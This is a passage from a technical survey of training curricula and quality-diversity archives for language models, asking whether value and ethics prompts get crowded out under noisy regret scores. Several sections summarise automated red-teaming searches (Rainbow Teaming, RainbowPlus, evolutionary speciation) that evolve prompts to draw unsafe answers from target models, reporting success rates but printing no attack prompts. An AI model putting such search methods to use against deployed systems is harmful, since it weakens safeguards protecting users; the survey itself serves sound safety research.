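DoReMi fixes the domain shares before the main run. Other methods revise them during training by treating the choice of what to train on as a bandit problem, in which a gambler learns which of several slot machines pays best while still trying the others in case one pays better. Each machine corresponds to a domain or a single problem, and the payout is some measure of what the solver learned.

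#### Scoring a domain by its benefit to others

Yang and colleagues' method, TAC, trains on one domain at a time and gives it a score made of two parts:

$$S = 0.2\,L + 0.8\,T$$

L is learnability, which TAC estimates from how far the rewards for each question's answers lie from their average and then standardises. T measures transfer. For each domain, TAC keeps a running average of the direction in which training steps push the model's parameters. A domain whose direction agrees with the others gets a T near 1, and the one that agrees least gets a T near 0. Tracking the directions adds less than 1% to training time because training already computes them.

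TAC keeps sampling every domain, mainly because it turns the scores into probabilities that differ only moderately. If two domains are identical except that one has the highest T and the other the lowest, TAC draws the second about 39% as often as the first. With six domains, differences in transfer alone could not reduce a domain's share of draws below about 7%. TAC also cycles through all the domains five times at the start of each pass through the data and gives a small bonus to those it has rarely chosen. After the opening rounds, that bonus raises a domain's chances of being drawn by at most about 10%.

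The experiments covered mathematics, coding, logic, simulation (predicting what programs do), tables and science, with 1,000 training questions in each. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The learnability bandit uses L alone.

| Method | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 1.7B, unequal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 17.8 | 22.2 | – |
| Random domain each time | 31.8 | 29.2 | 30.8 |
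| Mathematics first, then the rest | 32.0 | 29.7 | – |
| Learnability bandit | 32.1 | 28.5 | 31.2 |
| TAC | 33.9 | 31.3 | 32.7 |

The learnability bandit is the closest of these methods to a regret-driven creator. By about step 60, half its training was on science, which had briefly been the most learnable domain, and science remained its main domain afterwards. A program checked every answer, so poor scoring can't explain the concentration. The bandit did about as well as random choice on one model and slightly worse on the other, within the variation between runs. Without the transfer term, the bandit draws a domain only a tenth as often as one that is two standard deviations more learnable.

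TAC scores a domain by how much it helps the rest of the training set, so it does not specifically protect neglected domains. A value domain could matter a great deal to users without improving performance on logic puzzles. If nothing else in training resembled moral advice, TAC would give moral advice a low T and train on it less.

Yang and colleagues left judged domains for future work, so it is unclear how TAC would handle unreliable scores. Random noise would push the model in inconsistent directions, so a noisy domain would tend to get a low T and lose share. Compression would matter less, since TAC compares only directions. The learnability term is harder to defend because it uses rescaled rewards, so closely bunched scores count as much as widely spread ones. For normally distributed scores, it would be about 0.8 before standardisation, whether they spanned a tenth of the scale or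 all of it. A pass-or-fail domain gets the same value when the solver succeeds 20% or 80% of the time. A judged domain could therefore look permanently learnable unless its scores were exactly tied.

#### Actor-Curator

*ACTOR-CURATOR* (Gu, Light and colleagues, 2026) trains a second language model, a curator with 0.6 billion parameters, to choose individual problems. In each round, the system draws candidates from a fixed distribution, and the curator selects some of them for training the solver. The system then measures how much more likely the solver has become to give the answers that scored above average, and how much less likely to give the others. The curator learns to favour problems where that shift was large. Results count for more on problems that the curator was unlikely to select, which corrects for how rarely it selects them.

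The table shows each method's best percentage accuracy in the first 100 training steps for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 solver. For each test, the middle column shows the better result from two earlier methods, the learnability bandit and one that targets a 50% success rate.

| Test | Uniform sampling | Better earlier curriculum | Actor-Curator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles (Countdown) | 44.7 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
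| Logic puzzles (Zebra) | 35.1 | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| Pattern puzzles (ARC-1D) | 26.7 | 27.9 | 36.4 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 83.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Harder competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 23.3 | 23.3 | 30.0 |

The gain on pattern puzzles is substantial, but the gain on AIME is only two more problems out of 30, and uniform sampling did better on MATH500. Total training time rose by about 9%. Each curriculum covered one kind of puzzle or mathematics, so the experiments don't show how the curator would divide training between domains.

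The method sets a minimum probability for every problem the curator considers, and the fixed distribution guarantees that each problem sometimes becomes a candidate. But this minimum applies to individual problems, so a domain with few problems would have a small guaranteed share, which would shrink as other domains grew.

Gu and colleagues describe Actor-Curator as best suited to tasks with objectively verifiable rewards, and its measure of improvement shows why. It uses the same answers and scores that drove the training step. Suppose a judge gives two equally good answers 0.7 and 0.3 by chance. Training makes the first 10% more likely and the second 10% less likely. The deviations from the average score are +0.2 and −0.2, so the estimated improvement is

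$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1.1 \times 0.2 - 0.9 \times 0.2) = 0.02$$

although the solver is no better than before. If the answers did differ in quality but a compressing judge gave them 0.52 and 0.48, the same change in probabilities would produce an estimate of only 0.002. Scoring fresh answers after the training step would correct the first error, at the price of more answers to write and judge.

### Does a neglected domain suffer?

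Reducing a domain's share of training does no harm if training on other domains teaches the same skill. Yang and colleagues measured this by training on one domain at a time. Training on tables raised accuracy on simulation questions by 14.6 percentage points, compared with only 5.0 for training on mathematics. Mathematics and coding helped the other domains least, possibly because the base models had already seen so much of both. If this result holds more widely, eva's drift towards mathematics and coding favoured the domains that help the others least. Mixed training beat every single-domain run in all six domains, including the one each run was trained on, though the mixed runs could draw on six times as many questions.

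*Olmo 3* tested neglect more directly by leaving data out of the mix in a late phase of pretraining, and each reduced mix lost most in the areas its missing data covered. A mix without mathematics, coding or reasoning data scored 27.5 in mathematics, compared with 57.3 for the final mix, and gained almost nothing elsewhere. A mix without question-answering or instruction data scored 60.8 in mathematics, but its score on multiple-choice questions outside science and mathematics fell from 77.4 to 69.6.

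Safety is the closest domain to value questions for which this kind of evidence exists. Leaving the safety data out of Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's safety score from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed about the same. Leaving out the mathematics data lowered the score on school mathematics problems from 76.2 to 64.1, with safety at 93.5. Neither domain's data made up for the loss of the other's, so a curriculum that replaced safety prompts with mathematics prompts would have had the full drop in safety.

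Neglect later in training had milder effects. The next table shows safety scores at each of the three stages for models that had no safety category in their reinforcement learning.

| Model | After imitation | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
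| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Reinforcement learning changed the safety score by between −2.3 and +3.5 points. The largest drops came earlier, during Tülu 3's DPO stage, when 15% of the prompts were about safety. When the developers extended Olmo 3 Think 32B's reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps, its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, although no share of the prompts was reserved for safety. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1 over the same steps, even though a fifth of the prompts were reserved for chat.

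However, the improvement may not come entirely from transfer. Another third of Olmo 3's chat prompts came from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, in which 12% of the prompts concern safety. If the sample kept that proportion, it contained about 840 safety prompts. Like other safety tests, this one also probably measures when a model refuses more than how well it advises.

Training on a single domain is riskier than training on a mix. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that reinforcement learning in one environment often caused permanent losses on other benchmarks, while training on all environments together gave steady gains. *Olmo 3* found that training only on checkable instructions improved instruction-following but lowered AlpacaEval scores, and that a mix of domains avoided this trade-off. Value questions therefore seem most at risk if a curriculum narrows to a few subjects, as it did in the self-play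 systems, or if the model had not already learned to handle such questions well.

The most relevant evidence on ethical questions comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell almost to zero, even though advising someone else is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Documents about the principles Claude should follow and stories about AI systems that behaved well also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

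So a creator that dropped questions like the one about the car keys might worsen the solver's own behavior as well as its advice. However, Kutasov and colleagues added training data, and removing such data from a later stage may not do as much harm as adding it did good. Their results also suggest that a domain's share is a poor measure of how well it is protected. A domain could meet its minimum share with copies of a benchmark that teach the solver little that generalizes.

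The questions counted toward a floor would also need to vary. A thousand versions of the dilemma about a father with dementia could meet the floor without making the model any better at questions about fair pay or contested elections.

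## Experiments with archives of prompts

An archive keeps the best prompt in each of its cells, so it can supply the variety that a domain floor doesn't guarantee. In experiments since 2023, archives have usually widened coverage but have improved the trained model less consistently.

### How MAP-Elites fills a grid

Most of these experiments build on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). One of their examples is a search for the fastest robot of every height and weight. The user first chooses a measure of performance, here speed, and the dimensions of the grid, here height and weight, and divides each dimension into intervals. The algorithm generates some random designs, places them in their cells, and then repeats four steps:

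1. Choose a filled cell at random and copy its elite.
2. Alter the copy.
3. Measure the new item's performance and features, and use the features to find its cell.
4. Keep the new item if the cell is empty or if it beats the elite there. Otherwise discard it.

In an archive of prompts, a language model alters the prompts, the features might be domain and question type, and a regret estimate could measure performance.

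The fourth step protects domains with low scores, because a coding prompt and a moral dilemma never compete for the same cell. Within a cell, the scorer still determines which dilemma becomes the elite, and compression by itself doesn't change the order. An empty cell accepts any item that belongs in it, whereas Prism's coverage bonus doesn't help a question that fails the difficulty gate.

Altering an elite from one cell can also produce an item for another. For example, a coding prompt about filling a work rota could become a question about who should have to work over the holidays. Mouret and Clune cite evidence that filling cells this way produces better elites than searching for each cell separately. They also warn that some cells may stay empty, either because no item can have that combination of features or because the search fails to find one.

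### Twelve cells compared with selection by score

Suppose a grid has four domains and three question types: solving a case, comparing two options and finding a flaw. The pool starts with the same number of prompts in each of the twelve cells. All prompts in a cell have the same invented regret estimate, and rewrites stay in their cell. The table lists each domain's estimates in the order of the question types above and shows its share of the training prompts under five ways of choosing them.

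| Domain | Regret estimates | By score, first round | By score, third round | Highest-scoring half | Archive, cells equally likely | Archive, cells weighted by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 39% | 53% | 50% | 25% | 39% |
| Mathematics | 0.55, 0.45, 0.35 | 35% | 40% | 50% | 25% | 35% |
| Writing | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 20% | 7% | 0% | 25% | 20% |
| Ethics | 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 | 6% | 0.2% | 0% | 25% | 6% |

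Without an archive, the differences compound as in the earlier calculation, and the mix of ethical prompts also changes. By the third round, few ethical prompts remain. Of these, 58% are requests to find a flaw in an argument, and only an eighth are about a specific case, such as whether to hide a father's car keys.

With an archive, each topic's share of the training prompts stays the same in every round, because each cell of the grid holds one prompt however often the creator has drawn it. But the shares depend on how the creator draws from the grid. If it weights the cells by score, ethics gets only 6%, though it still has 6% in the tenth round.

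### Rainbow Teaming and RainbowPlus

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) applies MAP-Elites to safety testing by searching for prompts that lead a target model to give unsafe answers. The main archive has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten kinds of risk and ten styles of attack. The search picks a parent prompt and a destination cell, and a language model rewrites the parent to fit that cell.

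This rule aims new prompts at low-scoring cells more often than at high-scoring ones, which is the reverse of regret weighting. A value domain with compressed scores would therefore get more attempts. Some of those attempts might be wasted, because scores in those cells could stay low no matter how good the prompts became.

A judge model decides whether a new prompt replaces the elite by comparing the target's answers to the two prompts and picking the less safe one. Samvelyan and colleagues prefer comparisons to scores partly because scores on a fixed scale eventually reach the maximum, after which they can't show that a new prompt is better. Comparisons could help in value domains, because a judge that gives two answers the same score may still prefer one when comparing them directly. An archive only requires a judgment of which of two prompts in a cell is better, whereas Eva requires scores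 whose sizes are comparable across domains.

After 2,000 steps, at least 90% of the prompts in the archives drew unsafe answers from their target models. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried two simpler searches against one model, and both did worse. One wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other rewrote prompts only within their own cells, so rewriting across cells evidently helped.

The method also worked for trivia questions, with a grid of topics, question words and lengths. The search looked for questions that a small model would answer wrongly, and a judge compared the small model's answers with those of a larger model, much as PAIRED compares its solver with an antagonist. The search filled 97% of the cells. A search that wrote each question from scratch filled 90%, and the cells it missed were mostly for short questions.

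A full grid can still contain little variety. Rainbow Teaming normally rejects a rewrite whose wording is too close to that of the prompt it came from. Without that filter, the success rate of the safety prompts rose from 92% to 99%, but a measure of how much their wording overlapped rose from 0.42 to 0.79, because the search reused effective prompts in many cells.

#### Training on the archive

Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives against a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and trained it on 12 of them, using refusals written by a larger model. The success rate of the 300 prompts in the other three archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. The model's scores on school mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than a percentage point.

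Those 300 prompts came from the same grid and the same kind of search as the training prompts, so they were an easy test. When the team ran a new search against the trained model, 39% of the resulting prompts succeeded. That is still a large improvement, but the team didn't train a comparison model on 1,200 prompts found without an archive, so the grid's contribution is unknown. The only correct response in training was a refusal, which also makes it simpler than training on moral dilemmas. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Rainbow Teaming has since helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

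#### Several prompts in each cell

One prompt per cell is enough for testing but too few for most training. In *RainbowPlus*, Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025) keep every prompt that scores above 0.6, where the score is a judge model's probability that the target's answer is unsafe. Against one target, their method collected about 10,400 prompts, while Rainbow Teaming kept 100. They report similar variety in wording for both methods, but they measured it on one prompt per cell, so the figure doesn't show how varied the full collection is.

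A single threshold makes the domains compete again. In the twelve-cell example, a threshold of 0.2 would leave all three ethics cells empty. A lower threshold would still let high-scoring cells accumulate far more prompts than the others, so a creator that drew each stored prompt with equal probability would favour those cells. An archive meant to protect value questions would do better to give each cell the same number of places and fill them with the cell's best prompts.

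### Archives that produce training data

Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQ*, tried an archive with a limited number of places in each cell. They sorted mathematics problems by the combination of skills needed to solve them, with up to three skills from a list of 100. A problem's score was the solver's failure rate, provided the solver succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time. For comparison, they ran a much simpler method that rewrote problems chosen at random from a fixed set of 7,500.

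The archive produced training problems with about 3,000 different combinations of skills, compared with 2,000 for the simple method. The model trained on the archive's problems solved 44% of the test problems, up from the starting model's 38% but below the 47% solved by the model trained on the simple method's problems. The archive's model also did worse on harder competition problems, where one might expect variety to help.

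Havrilla and colleagues suggest two reasons. The archive method produced fewer usable problems per attempt. It also tended to keep problems with faulty solutions, because the solver often failed to reproduce those solutions, and it then generated more faulty problems from the ones it kept.

The niches were more useful as a filter after generation. In a second experiment, Havrilla and colleagues used several methods to select training sets of equal size from about 150,000 usable problems produced by the simple method. Choosing difficult problems from a wide range of skill combinations gave the best results at nearly every size, up to three points better than random choice. With about 32,000 examples, this approach reached 45.5%, within 1.5 points of the best model from the first experiment, which had trained on 500,000.

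Choosing for variety alone didn't improve accuracy on problems like those in the original set, but it raised the share of harder competition problems solved within 96 attempts from 19% to 25%. Developers who tested only on familiar kinds of prompt could therefore miss the benefit of keeping a rare domain. For value questions, these results favour generating prompts freely, then using a grid to choose among them, so that a misleading score can't affect which prompts are generated next.

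#### An archive that changes with the solver

*DéjàQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a regret-driven curriculum with an archive. Its archive sorts mathematics word problems by everyday setting, such as professional, economic or recreational, and scores them by learnability. The model being trained also creates new problems by moving existing ones to another setting, adding irrelevant details or changing the mathematics. The rewrites target cells with low learnability. Stored scores fade over time because a once-useful problem may have become too easy, and some cells periodically get a problem from the original set.

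Röpke and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that already followed instructions. The table gives its accuracy in percent after different kinds of training.

| Training | Problems like the originals | Longer versions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 | 62.6 | 68.0 |
| Original problems, chosen at random | 85.4 | 51.6 | 62.6 |
| Archive of original problems only | 87.6 | 46.4 | 63.2 |
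| Archive with new settings | 94.1 | 64.4 | 67.4 |
| Archive with all three kinds of rewriting | 94.1 | 65.5 | 69.6 |

The archive of original problems did no better overall than random choice, and both made the model worse. The model improved with the rewritten problems, but no run rewrote problems without an archive, so the experiment doesn't show whether the archive contributed. The differences in competition mathematics between the starting model and the models in the last two rows are also well within the margin of error.

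DéjàQ favours recent problems with high learnability when it fills a training batch. It therefore resembles the last column of the twelve-cell table, where a low-scoring domain stays in the archive but gets a small share of training.

### Archives of subjective text

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses archives for texts whose quality and category have no exact measure. The archives hold opinions about eating vegetables and plant-based food, stories about a spy and a politician, and poems, all of them finished texts rather than prompts. One language model writes a new text using existing ones as examples, and another judges how good it is and which cell it belongs in. The cells for opinions, for example, range from negative to positive.

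The team measured success by adding up the highest quality score in each cell, counting empty cells as zero. The archive clearly beat the other methods on opinions and stories by the judge model's own scores. Human readers found a smaller advantage. The table compares three of the methods, averaged over the opinions and two sets of stories.

| Method | Quality and coverage, judged by people | Average quality rating |
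|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.772 | 3.90 |
| Same three hand-picked examples every time | 0.767 | 4.13 |
| Search for quality alone | 0.650 | 3.53 |

The search for quality alone most resembles selection by score, and it did clearly worse than the archive. But showing the model three examples that covered the intended range worked about as well as the archive, and readers slightly preferred the resulting texts. The readers were authors of the paper and selected colleagues, who didn't know which method had produced each text.

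The poetry experiments had a similar result. The first version of the archive left some combinations of genre and tone empty, including limericks. Telling the model which genre and tone to aim for fixed this, but asking for a random genre and tone without an archive worked about as well. A capable creator might likewise cover a list of moral topics if a program named one each time.

The most encouraging result for value questions is that people agreed with the model about a text's category 83% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. Recognising that a prompt is a dilemma about loyalty is probably much easier than grading the answers to it. If so, an archive could sort value questions into the right categories even if its scorer judged the answers poorly.

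### Keeping more than one good answer

A solver can lose all but one way of answering a moral question even if the curriculum keeps the question. In *EliteReplay*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) used an archive to prevent this kind of loss in database queries. Before reinforcement learning, they searched for correct queries that answered the same question by different approaches. A language model proposed the list of approaches after reading sample queries, and the archive kept the shortest correct query for each approach. During training, 5% of the objective's weight went to reproducing the stored queries.

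The trained model still used 62% of the strategies that had given the base model correct answers. Four other training methods preserved only 34–39%. Given 128 attempts, the model solved 74.8% of the questions, slightly more than the best of the other four.

The method also helped with ambiguous questions. For instance, "employees of a department" could mean current staff or everyone who has ever worked there. In 128 attempts, the model wrote correct queries for both readings of 27.0% of such questions, compared with 14.2% for the best alternative. The base model's rate was 37.0%, so the archive reduced the narrowing but did not prevent it.

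A similar archive for the car-keys question could hold one careful answer that recommends hiding the keys and another that recommends a driving assessment first. Moussa and colleagues could check every query by running it before storing it, but people would have to approve the stored answers for moral advice, which might be practical for a few thousand questions.

### Fixed grids and emergent niches

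A fixed grid requires someone to list the categories in advance. Prism's computed clusters avoid this, but they stay the same throughout training. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) let the categories form and change during a search for prompts that produce unsafe answers. The search groups similar prompts into species and uses the species when choosing parents for new prompts.

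Shelar and Desell compared two measures of similarity between prompts. One compares the prompts' embeddings, and the other uses a model to judge whether two prompts logically imply each other. The researchers combined each measure with two ways of grouping prompts into species. The first put a prompt in a species if it was close enough to the species' best member, and the second if it belonged to a chain in which each prompt was close to the next.

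On a collection of 3,139 prompts, embeddings with chaining produced 167 species, and only 1.7% of their members were off-topic. Logical implication with chaining produced ten species, one of which held 96% of the grouped prompts, and 80.6% of the members were off-topic. Chaining can group prompts on very different subjects. A question about hiding a father's car keys could link to one about lost car keys, which could link to one about replacing a lock. The moral question would then compete with questions about car repair.

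The choice of similarity measure had less effect on the scores. In new searches, both chaining versions reached a median score of 0.80 for their 50 best prompts, compared with 0.60 for a search without species. The chaining versions also scored higher than the versions based on a best member, but this difference was not reliable over ten runs. Despite their equal median scores, logical implication with chaining typically ended with two species, while embeddings with chaining ended with 55.

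Counting species wouldn't have been enough either, because searches with more species didn't consistently find more varied high-scoring prompts. In all versions, the best prompts became more alike as the search went on.

These searches stop taking parents from a species after seven generations without a better top score, which would be risky for value questions. If a scorer scored moral dilemmas within a narrow range, real improvements might barely raise the scores, and the search would stop developing those prompts too early.

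A fixed cell is safer than a niche that may merge with another when developers already know which domain they want to protect. Emergent niches are better at finding kinds of question that nobody thought to list. An archive could combine the two by using fixed cells for broad value domains and letting species form inside them.

### Who draws the categories

An archive preserves variety only in the features that define its grid. Bradley and colleagues found this when they sorted stories about a spy and a politician by which character was the hero. Many of the stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters dealt with each other. An archive with a single category for ethics could fill up with dilemmas about honesty and contain none about fairness.

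The number of categories also affects the share of cells given to ethics. In the twelve-cell example, ethics has a quarter of the cells. If a developer split coding into five programming languages, the grid would have eight domains, and ethics would have 12.5% of the cells even though no score had changed.

#### Taxonomies of values

The most detailed list available comes from *Values in the Wild* (2025), which organises more than 3,000 values that Claude expressed in real conversations into a hierarchy with five broad areas. Because the list reflects one model and its users, it could omit a value that matters to many people if Claude seldom expresses it or its users seldom raise the subject.

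Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, turned that list into test questions to find contradictions and gaps in the documents that set out how a developer's models should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had three language models write a request that brought each pair into conflict. In one, a user wants a short statement for a company's board promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve its costs. The models also wrote two slanted versions of each request, one favouring each value. After removing failed attempts, the team had more than 410,000 scenarios.

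The 3,307 values on the list form about 5.5 million pairs, and the sample included fewer than 3% of them. A middle level of the hierarchy has 26 categories, which form 325 pairs. An archive with one cell for each of these pairs would be practical, and developers could check by hand whether the categories left anything out.

Zhang and colleagues ranked the scenarios by how much models disagreed on them, which doesn't require knowing the best answer. They collected answers from twelve models, and a judge model rated how strongly each answer favoured or opposed the two values, from 0 to 6. They measured disagreement by the spread of these ratings. To avoid repetition, they then chose scenarios that were far apart in meaning, giving extra weight to those with more disagreement.

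An archive of value questions could choose its elites by the same measure of disagreement, which would avoid grading moral advice. But this would miss a question to which every model gave the same careless answer. Disagreement can also come from unclear rules instead of a difficult choice. Three judge models agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.42) when they checked answers against OpenAI's published specification.

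Other projects use much smaller grids. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) has 36 scenarios, covering 12 pairs of values and three domains. In one scenario, a country's wish for regional power conflicts with the harm its water project would do downstream. *Right vs. Right* (2024) had a model write dilemmas in batches of five, each for a given domain and pair of values. For *Geometry of Values* (2026), a model wrote 4,000 dilemmas for each pair of values, 200 from each of 20 hand-written situations.

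Prompts in these collections don't compete for places, so low scores can't push a topic out. The collections work more like a detailed domain floor than an archive, and they could supply an archive's cells and first prompts.

Many dilemmas also belong in more than one cell. Hiding a father's car keys sets his independence against other people's safety, but it also involves deceiving him. If an archive files the question only under independence and safety, the cell for honesty may look empty even though the archive already covers honesty. Filing the question in both cells would let one good dilemma fill several cells.

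#### What a filled cell contains

A prompt can fill a cell in the archive without being a useful example of the cell's category. In one of DéjàQ's rewrites, a problem about fog spreading over a city became one about artificial fog in a scientific experiment. The numbers and the answer stayed the same, but the problem now counted as scientific. A creator could similarly fill a cell for medical ethics with an arithmetic problem about dividing vaccine doses among clinics.

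Rainbow Teaming is especially vulnerable to this mistake because it files each rewrite in the cell it was meant for, without checking that it belongs there. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this method because classifiers also make errors. EliteReplay files each query by the approach it actually uses, even if the search targeted a different one.

Automatic measures of quality can also overrate prompts. In a version of Rainbow Teaming for computer security, an automatic scorer counted every prompt in the archives as successful, while human experts confirmed 80% to 94% of them. Before relying on an archive's coverage of value questions, developers should have people read a sample from each cell and check that the prompts belong there and pose a real moral question.

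## Archives when the scores are noisy

An archive can reserve a permanent place for a value domain and still fill it with poor prompts. Suppose a cell for conflicts between independence and safety has received a hundred candidates, including the question about hiding a father's car keys and one about reminding him to wear a coat. The solver gives six equally good answers to the coat question, but an erratic judge rates one very high and another very low. The coat question therefore has the widest gap between scores and becomes the cell's elite. MAP-Elites never scores an elite again, so the question stays until another prompt has a wider gap.

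### How far an elite's score overstates its quality

The elite is the candidate with the highest observed score, so it usually owes its place partly to luck. The earlier noise model gives the size of this effect if quality now means how useful a prompt is for training, and the score is its regret estimate. Let the quality of the prompts in a cell have standard deviation t and the errors in their scores standard deviation s. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the elite's expected score and quality are

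$$\text{score} = 2.51\sqrt{t^2+s^2}, \qquad \text{quality} = 2.51\,\frac{t^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}$$

Both are measured from the cell's average prompt. The table uses illustrative values, and its last column shows what a perfect scorer would find.

| Cell | t | s | Scorings per candidate | Elite's score | Elite's quality | Quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.56 | 2.46 | 2.51 |
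| Noisy ethics | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.80 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Noisy ethics | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 1.48 | 1.06 | 1.25 |

After one scoring of each candidate, the ethics elite has a higher score than the coding elite, but its true quality is only a fifth of that score. Averaging ten independent scorings of every candidate recovers most of the quality lost to noise.

Searching longer helps much less. With 1,000 ethics candidates scored once each, the elite's score would rise to 3.62 but its quality only to 0.72. Scoring 100 candidates ten times each would also take 1,000 scorings, but the elite's quality would be 1.06. Scoring 100 candidates once and then the top ten another ten times each takes only 200 scorings and finds an elite with a quality of about 0.97.

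An elite with a lucky score also keeps better prompts out. A new prompt with a quality of 1.5 would have only about a 10% chance of beating a score of 2.80 on its first attempt. If the creator scored both prompts ten more times and compared only the new averages, the better one would win about 98% of the time.

These figures assume that quality and errors follow normal distributions, that errors are independent, and that the candidates are unrelated. Rewrites of the same elite resemble one another, so a hundred of them offer less choice than a hundred unrelated prompts. Errors are independent only if the solver writes new answers for each scoring. If the judge rates the same six answers again, the average still depends on which answers the solver happened to write, and a best-minus-worst gap varies a lot by chance. In the earlier noisy ethics case, the average gap was 2.83, but the largest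 gap among 100 equally useful prompts of that kind would be about 5.5.

Repeated scoring doesn't remove a bias that all the scorings share. As *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out, when candidates have different biases, choosing the highest score also selects for bias. If half the error variance in the ethics cell came from shared bias, ten scorings would raise the elite's quality only to 0.70, and no number of scorings could raise it above 0.72.

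### The same error in experiments on instructions

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this selection error in instructions written by a language model. A Qwen model repeatedly rewrote the instruction it followed for a task, such as classifying questions or sorting bank customers' requests. In each round it wrote four versions, and the system kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction on a small set of test items. Hu and Tang then tested the instructions on 600 other items.

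With 16 items for selection, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those items than on the others. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In separate runs that checked every rewrite, most first rewrites of a one-sentence instruction helped on some tasks, but only 4% to 39% of later ones were real improvements. A formula like the one above predicted what fraction of a winner's measured advantage was real, with an average error of about 0.06. It overestimated that fraction where a few rewrites were disastrous.

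The error also appeared in GEPA, an established prompt optimiser that returns the instruction with the best validation score. With 16 validation items, GEPA appeared to improve the sorting of bank requests by 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2 points.

These systems kept one instruction at a time rather than an archive, and they used fixed rules to score answers. The noise in the scores came mainly from the small number of test items. A judge model grading moral advice would add its own errors.

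Stricter rules for replacing the current instruction didn't solve the problem. One rule chose a rewrite using half the items and accepted it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half. Over whole runs, this rule ended 1.6 points below keeping whichever instruction scored higher, a difference that could be due to chance. A stricter statistical test lost 7.4 and 12.3 points on question classification because it rejected too many real improvements. Larger selection sets improved the final instructions for that task but not for school mathematics. Better measurement therefore doesn't guarantee better instructions, especially when few candidates are improvements.

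### Quality-diversity methods for noisy scores

Researchers in robotics have developed several ways to keep items that scored well by luck out of an archive. The simplest is to score each new item many times before comparing it with the elite, but this uses most of the budget on items that are clearly poor. Justesen, Risi and Mouret (2019), in *MAP-Elites for Noisy Domains by Adaptive Sampling*, proposed concentrating the scorings on promising items. A new item replaces an elite only if it is still ahead after being scored as many times as the elite. Each time a new item loses, the elite is scored again, so the score of an elite that has beaten many new items is based on many scorings.

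Noise can also put an item in the wrong cell. Justesen and colleagues therefore let an elite "drift" to another cell if later evaluations show that it belongs there. They keep runners-up in each cell to replace elites that leave.

Misplaced items would be especially harmful in an archive of value questions. In the earlier twelve-cell example, coding prompts had regret estimates of up to 0.60, while no ethical prompt scored above 0.10. A coding prompt filed under ethics by mistake would outscore every ethical prompt in its cell. If a classifier misfiled one coding prompt in a hundred, a search that produced 300 coding prompts would have a 95% chance of putting at least one in an ethics cell. Coding and ethical prompts would then compete for the same cell, which the archive was meant to prevent. More accurate regret estimates wouldn't help, because the coding prompt's high score could be correct.

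#### Deep-Grid

Deep-Grid avoids repeated scoring by keeping a population in each cell. Flageat and Cully (2020), in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, stored up to 50 items per cell. Once a cell is full, each new item replaces a randomly chosen one, even if the old item has a higher score. To pick a parent, the algorithm draws a cell uniformly, then draws an item from it with probability proportional to its score. An item that scored well by luck will eventually be replaced, and its offspring are unlikely to score as well. A good item tends to produce good offspring in the same cell, so its descendants gradually make up more of the cell's population.

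Flageat and Cully tested the method on a mathematical test function, a simulated arm and a simulated six-legged robot. Under ordinary MAP-Elites, fewer than 20% of the elites were in the right cell. With Deep-Grid, only about 20% were misplaced. Adaptive sampling without drifting did worse than ordinary MAP-Elites, because strong items in the wrong cell became nearly impossible to remove.

Like ACCEL, Deep-Grid depends on offspring resembling their parents, which is less certain for prompts. It also needs many offspring. The test function and arm experiments used 20 million evaluations for roughly 10,000 cells, or about 2,000 per cell. At that rate, an archive with 325 value cells and six answers per evaluation would take 3.9 million answers, 65 times as many as eva's solver writes to score 10,000 prompts.

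#### Spending a fixed share on old elites

Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Extract-QD Framework*, compared the main approaches with a new one, Extract-ME. In each generation, Extract-ME uses a quarter of its evaluations on items already in the archive and the rest on new ones. It removes the chosen archive items, rescores them, adds the results to their records and returns them to the cells where they now belong. Each cell holds up to eight items, and higher-ranked items are more likely to be rescored.

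| Method | Scorings of a new item | Items kept per cell | Later scorings |
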